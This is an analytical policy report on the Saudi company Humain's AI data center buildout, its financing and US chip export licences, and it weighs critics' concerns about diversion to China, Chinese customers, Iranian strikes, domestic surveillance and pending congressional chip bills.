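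Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement in October 2026 for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, an industrial city in the Neom development on the Red Sea. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) puts the start in the last quarter of 2027. xAI would be by far the largest tenant if its 500 megawatts went ahead. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) surveys Humain's building projects but does not include the xAI site, which is a weak sign that construction there has not begun.

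Humain also uses computing power for its own Arabic language model and cloud service. It is trying to create more demand through a planned $10 billion venture fund. According to Hancock, Amin has said the fund will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or employ staff in the kingdom.

### What has slowed the buildout

The wait for licences delayed the first chips by about six months. In 2025, while Humain was still waiting, Amin planned to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 megawatts at first. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips* reported that he told Bloomberg he had local regulatory approval for Nvidia's chips. Humain also needed American approval.

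No public source confirms that either site has reached 100 megawatts. In October 2026 Humain was still looking for a contractor to build a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh for about $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). That data center may not be the one Amin meant.

At Oxagon, Humain and the developer DataVolt have started work on 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, which they expect to be available in 2028. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that DataVolt and Neom agreed in February 2025, before Humain existed, on a first phase of 1.5 gigawatts by 2028.

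It is hard to tell how much the war with Iran has contributed. Attacks on data centers elsewhere in the Gulf have made the region a riskier place to build, and Dammam is on the Gulf coast. Humain said in September 2026 that the war had not delayed its timetable. The Oxagon groundbreaking, announced that month, is some evidence for this claim, while the postponement of the MI450 chips is evidence against it. But AMD's production schedule or a late building could explain the postponement just as well as the war.

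Money has become a clearer constraint. The Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely less on state capital, and Humain has begun preparing to sell shares to the public. Amin aims to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that Humain would then still be building, with most of its spending to come. Humain is also seeking $2.5 billion from investors for a data center fund. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates thinks Humain is seeking outside capital partly to prepare for export terms like those G42 obtained in the UAE.

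So far, the new money has come mainly from other parts of the Saudi state. Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, leaving the Public Investment Fund with 51%. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash this year. A week later, the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. These were the first loans under a January framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts of capacity.

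The larger loan, of up to $373 million, pays for substations and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. The other, of up to $293 million, pays for GPUs that would use about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies. At that rate, $11.7 million per megawatt, the 1.7 gigawatts of GPUs in 600,000 chips would cost roughly $20 billion. The cost is probably higher, since a loan seldom covers the full price of what it finances. Aramco's cash and the two loans total about $3.3 billion.

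Lenders and investors will want to know who will rent this capacity. Infra's published criteria require that customers for at least half of a project be under contract or in advanced negotiation before it releases financing. Nebius would take half of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, but Nexithon Technologies notes that this does not prove demand for the other 950 megawatts that the new grid connections could supply. If the power lines are completed before enough tenants arrive, the Saudi state will bear the cost of the idle capacity.

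## Whether the safeguards meet the critics' objections

Idle capacity in Saudi Arabia could also become a security problem for Washington, because an operator with empty data centers has more reason to accept customers it would otherwise turn away. Most objections to the chip sales concern who will use the computing power, while defenders mainly ask who would supply Saudi Arabia if the United States refused.

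### The case for selling

US policymakers have long debated whether to protect advanced AI by restricting it or to spread American chips and models until they become the global standard. Matthew Eitel of the Center for European Policy Analysis writes that the Trump administration is betting on spreading them. The administration's statements on Saudi Arabia support this view. The White House said the AI memorandum would give Saudi Arabia leading American systems and protect the technology from foreign influence, and the Commerce Department linked the approval of Humain's chip purchases to Trump's AI Action Plan.

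Mohammed Soliman made the argument at more length in his January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute. He thinks the United States must add computing power abroad as well as at home to stay ahead of China. Gulf data centers would also let American cloud companies serve Asia and Africa from sites Washington has approved. He calls the 35,000 chips modest, since a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000. He values the approval mainly as a precedent. Clear terms would give other governments a reason to buy American technology instead of Chinese.

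Soliman also notes that advanced chips keep their lead only briefly. He uses this to argue for faster deliveries, but it also supports the licensing system. Humain will need permission again whenever it wants the next generation, so after a breach it could lose access to future chips as well as the ones it already has.

The claim that a refusal would push Riyadh towards Chinese suppliers is harder to assess. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists tying the region's digital infrastructure to American technology as a benefit of the Gulf partnerships. There is some evidence of this for Humain's own hardware. In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for approval, Tareq Amin said that it would never buy equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company under US restrictions. The Japan Times (2025) reports that this was one of the guarantees Humain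 had given American officials. Other Saudi companies and ministries have continued to buy from both the United States and China. The argument also depends on a Chinese supplier being able to deliver comparable chips in comparable numbers, and Soliman does not name one.

### Could the chips end up in China?

After Trump's Gulf tour, Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) described a fear in Washington that China would obtain American chips through Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other third countries. That would require Chinese buyers willing to pay for chips they cannot legally import, and someone in the Gulf willing to pass them on. There is good evidence of the demand. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers containing its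 chips into China. Faisal does not link this smuggling to Saudi Arabia.

Humain would also find it hard to hide a loss. If it bought its whole allowance in Nvidia's racks of 72 processors, inspectors would have fewer than 500 racks to count:

35,000 ÷ 72 ≈ 486

Those racks would stand in a few known buildings, and a shortfall would put Humain's later licences at risk. Nvidia also announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, to adopt software that can track processors for US government audits. Humain's cloud business seems to fit that description, though Faisal does not list the companies.

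Physical diversion is the easiest objection for the safeguards to meet, provided someone other than Humain regularly counts the chips and checks the total against the seller's delivery records.

### Chinese customers and contractors

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not own. According to CFR, supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule worried that China and Russia would gain access to powerful chips by hiring cloud providers in nonaligned countries. Elizabeth Dent, a former Pentagon director for the Gulf, warns of routes that don't involve renting in The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (November 2026). She writes that China could gain access through a contractor, or through hardware or software connected to American systems, and that the Saudi or Emirati partner might not know.

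Saudi Arabia's dealings with Chinese technology companies give this objection some force. Huawei opened a group of data centers in Riyadh in September 2023 and says on Zawya that it holds a cloud services licence from a Saudi regulator. Defense One (2025) mentions a $400 million Huawei investment package from 2024. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that Huawei Cloud is helping the Saudi government build a big data platform. According to Techreport, Aramco offered its data centers to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, in February 2025. Aramco had no stake in Humain then, but it now owns 49%.

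More agreements followed around the start of September 2026, at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh. Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Tencent Cloud obtained a licence to serve Saudi clients in government and finance. Humain commissioned an Arabic-language model from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. Dent, writing for the Washington Institute that week, also listed a plan by Mobily, a Saudi telecoms operator, to build cloud infrastructure with BytePlus, which is part of ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok. She stressed that most of Humain's own partners are American.

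Humain's promises about China vary in breadth. Amin's pledge on Huawei covers what Humain buys, not whom it serves. Techreport, a weaker source, reports a much wider assurance that Chinese companies will not use Humain's data centers at all. Semafor describes a narrower promise, made as part of the deal for Humain's export licences, not to let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its chips. Humain will still offer customers Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run. Humain would hardly need a separate ban on training if the wider assurance still held.

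The training ban is probably the most useful of these promises, because BIS could punish a breach if the ban is a licence condition. But its scope is unclear, because Semafor does not define a frontier model or report where MiniMax will train the Arabic model. Running a finished Chinese model for Saudi customers gives its developer no computing power, but a Chinese company could rent chips to serve its own users without training anything on them. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for large rentals of this kind. A small rental, or a contractor with an administrator's password, could fall outside the rule.

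Dent and Dennis Ross, a former senior US official, argued soon after the Humain authorization that controls should depend on who has access to computing power, not only on where the hardware is. The Washington Institute's *Closing the Regulatory Gap in Trump's Middle East Strategy* sets out what this would require, including clear definitions of a tenant, separation between customers on the same cluster, and systems that outsiders can audit. An auditor of Humain would need to know who its customers are, who owns them, and which contractors can administer the machines, and would need to check the access logs. Humain has published none of this, so the objection stands.

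### Within range of Iran

Some in Washington also worry that American companies will build a growing share of AI data centers in the Gulf, leaving the United States dependent on foreign monarchies for computing power. The war with Iran has added a physical danger. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing mainly about the UAE in Just Security, object to placing critical infrastructure within easy range of drones and missiles. Iran struck data centers in the UAE and Bahrain early in the war and later hit Amazon's in Bahrain again. Their article mentions no strike on a Saudi data center, but Saudi Arabia is not meaningfully farther from Iran than the UAE is.

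Dent replies that companies are already paying for protection and insurance, and that governments should treat resilience as part of the investment. She concedes that air defenses can reduce the threat but not remove it. The sale's small size is a better answer for now. By Soliman's figure, 35,000 chips amount to 7% of a gigawatt, and losing them would hurt Humain far more than the United States.

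That answer will weaken if American companies move work to Saudi Arabia. Together AI, a US cloud company, agreed in September to a 250-megawatt data center that would link Saudi computing power to global demand, according to the Washington Institute. Cost may limit such moves. According to calculations published in Just Security, a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs excluding the computers, and annual war insurance of 0.5% of capital spending would probably make a UAE data center less profitable than an American one. If the same holds in Saudi Arabia, American companies have less reason to put essential work there. The United States' exposure depends on what these companies run in the kingdom and whether they keep a working copy elsewhere.

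### What Washington gets in return

Dent and Ross write that American leverage in critical minerals partnerships is highest before the infrastructure exists and the partners depend on each other. The same is probably true of data centers. Lawfare suggests that Washington could use its leverage over chips to ask Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services with American ones, and to ask the companies receiving chips to cut their operations with Chinese firms. Washington has obtained promises from Humain on Huawei and model training, along with Saudi investment pledges of doubtful size. There is no public sign that the Saudi government agreed to drop Chinese cloud providers, and Tencent's new licence came more than nine months after the chip approval.

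The sharpest criticism concerns the UAE. Just Security objects to the lack of Emirati concessions in July 2026 and points to financial ties between Trump's family and G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency firm, but it describes no such arrangement behind Humain's licence. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, is concerned more generally that reported business deals between Gulf leaders and Trump family entities are hindering a full security review.

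Dent, by contrast, in September called the Emirati decision a controlled upgrade, with security requirements, approved users and reciprocal investments. She recommends a similar phased path for Saudi Arabia, provided Washington can monitor how buyers use the chips and enforce limits on Chinese access. Publishing what the UAE promised would show which reading is right.

As long as Humain still needs licences, the Saudi arrangement is a better deal for Washington than the Emirati one. If Riyadh received the Emirati terms without the conditions Dent wants, the complaint about missing concessions would apply to Saudi Arabia too.

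### Can BIS check?

All of these safeguards need people to read the reports and visit the sites. The American Security Project urged Congress to grant all or nearly all of the Commerce Department's request to raise BIS's budget from $171 million to $303 million for fiscal year 2026. The request for a 77% increase suggests that the department thought the bureau was badly underfunded.

BIS may still be able to check Humain, which is one large buyer with a few sites. But the November 2026 rule gave the bureau much more to do, because it must now police the ownership of cloud customers around the world. The number of visits BIS makes to Humain each year, and whether it finds violations, would be better evidence of its ability to check the company than its budget is. BIS could publish its visit counts and findings without naming customers.

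Soliman, who supports the sales, and the American Security Project, which criticizes them, are asking for much the same disclosure. Soliman wants the department to publish its security requirements so that companies can invest with confidence, while the American Security Project wants BIS to clarify them for the sake of security.

### Surveillance inside Saudi Arabia

The known conditions on the sales concern China, and critics have paid less attention to how the Saudi state might use the chips at home. Dent and Ross say closer technology cooperation would strengthen capabilities that include surveillance and internal security. Just Security mentions reports that some government services already use Humain's new Nvidia hardware. Neither source documents an abuse involving these chips.

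A defender of the sales could argue that the Gulf states can buy surveillance technology from China anyway, as the UAE has done for years, according to Defense One. That weakens the claim that refusing to sell the chips would protect Saudi citizens, but it isn't a reason to omit a licence condition on domestic use. The Commerce Department has not announced such a condition. A list of Humain's government customers and what they use the chips for would show whether one is needed.

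### What Congress may add

Huang resigned in November 2026 amid allegations involving a suspected Chinese spy and the rerouting of advanced chips to China. The allegations, as Dent and Hancock report them, do not involve Humain. His resignation strengthened the lawmakers who wanted tighter controls. Within days, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass three chip bills, and the Republican chairman of the House China committee called for chip controls in the annual defense bill. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of protecting loopholes that China exploits.

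The three bills are the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment and does not directly affect Humain. They were already on their way into the defense bill in July (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). China has protested (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed and that the final text could appear within days. The bills are not yet law, and negotiators dropped an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defense bill after it had passed the Senate, according to Lawfare.

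Most of the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would not apply to an ordinary sale to Humain. As introduced in April, it covers buyers located in China and a few other countries of concern, and companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Under those terms, Humain could receive GB300s but a Saudi subsidiary of Tencent could not. The sponsor's later summary, from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips.

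The bill would also give Congress thirty days to review licences for less advanced chips. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, describes this as a review of exports to US adversaries, so Humain's next licence would not go to Congress. To block a licence, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

Two other parts could matter in Saudi Arabia. Faisal reports that one targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers, which would presumably include Humain's. The April text also lifts the licence requirement for chips that stay under the ownership and control of a "trusted United States person", outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. To qualify, companies would have to meet strict security and audit requirements, according to Tom's Hardware. An American cloud company that qualified could install its own chips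 in Riyadh without a licence, while Humain, as a Saudi company, would still need one. That would favor American-owned data centers in the kingdom, which are easier for Washington to control, but the US government would no longer have a say in how many chips they hold.

The Chip Security Act would apply to Humain's chips because the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 covers advanced chips exported to any foreign country. That version, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, requires a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, such as location checks or periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that periodic audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them.

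The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. If the bill became law in December 2026, the deadline would be December 2027, about six months after Humain plans to start installing its 21,000 Vera Rubin chips. Under the quoted wording, the requirement would probably not apply to chips that arrived before it took effect. The department could cover the Vera Rubin chips by imposing the requirement sooner or by writing the same checks into Humain's next licence.
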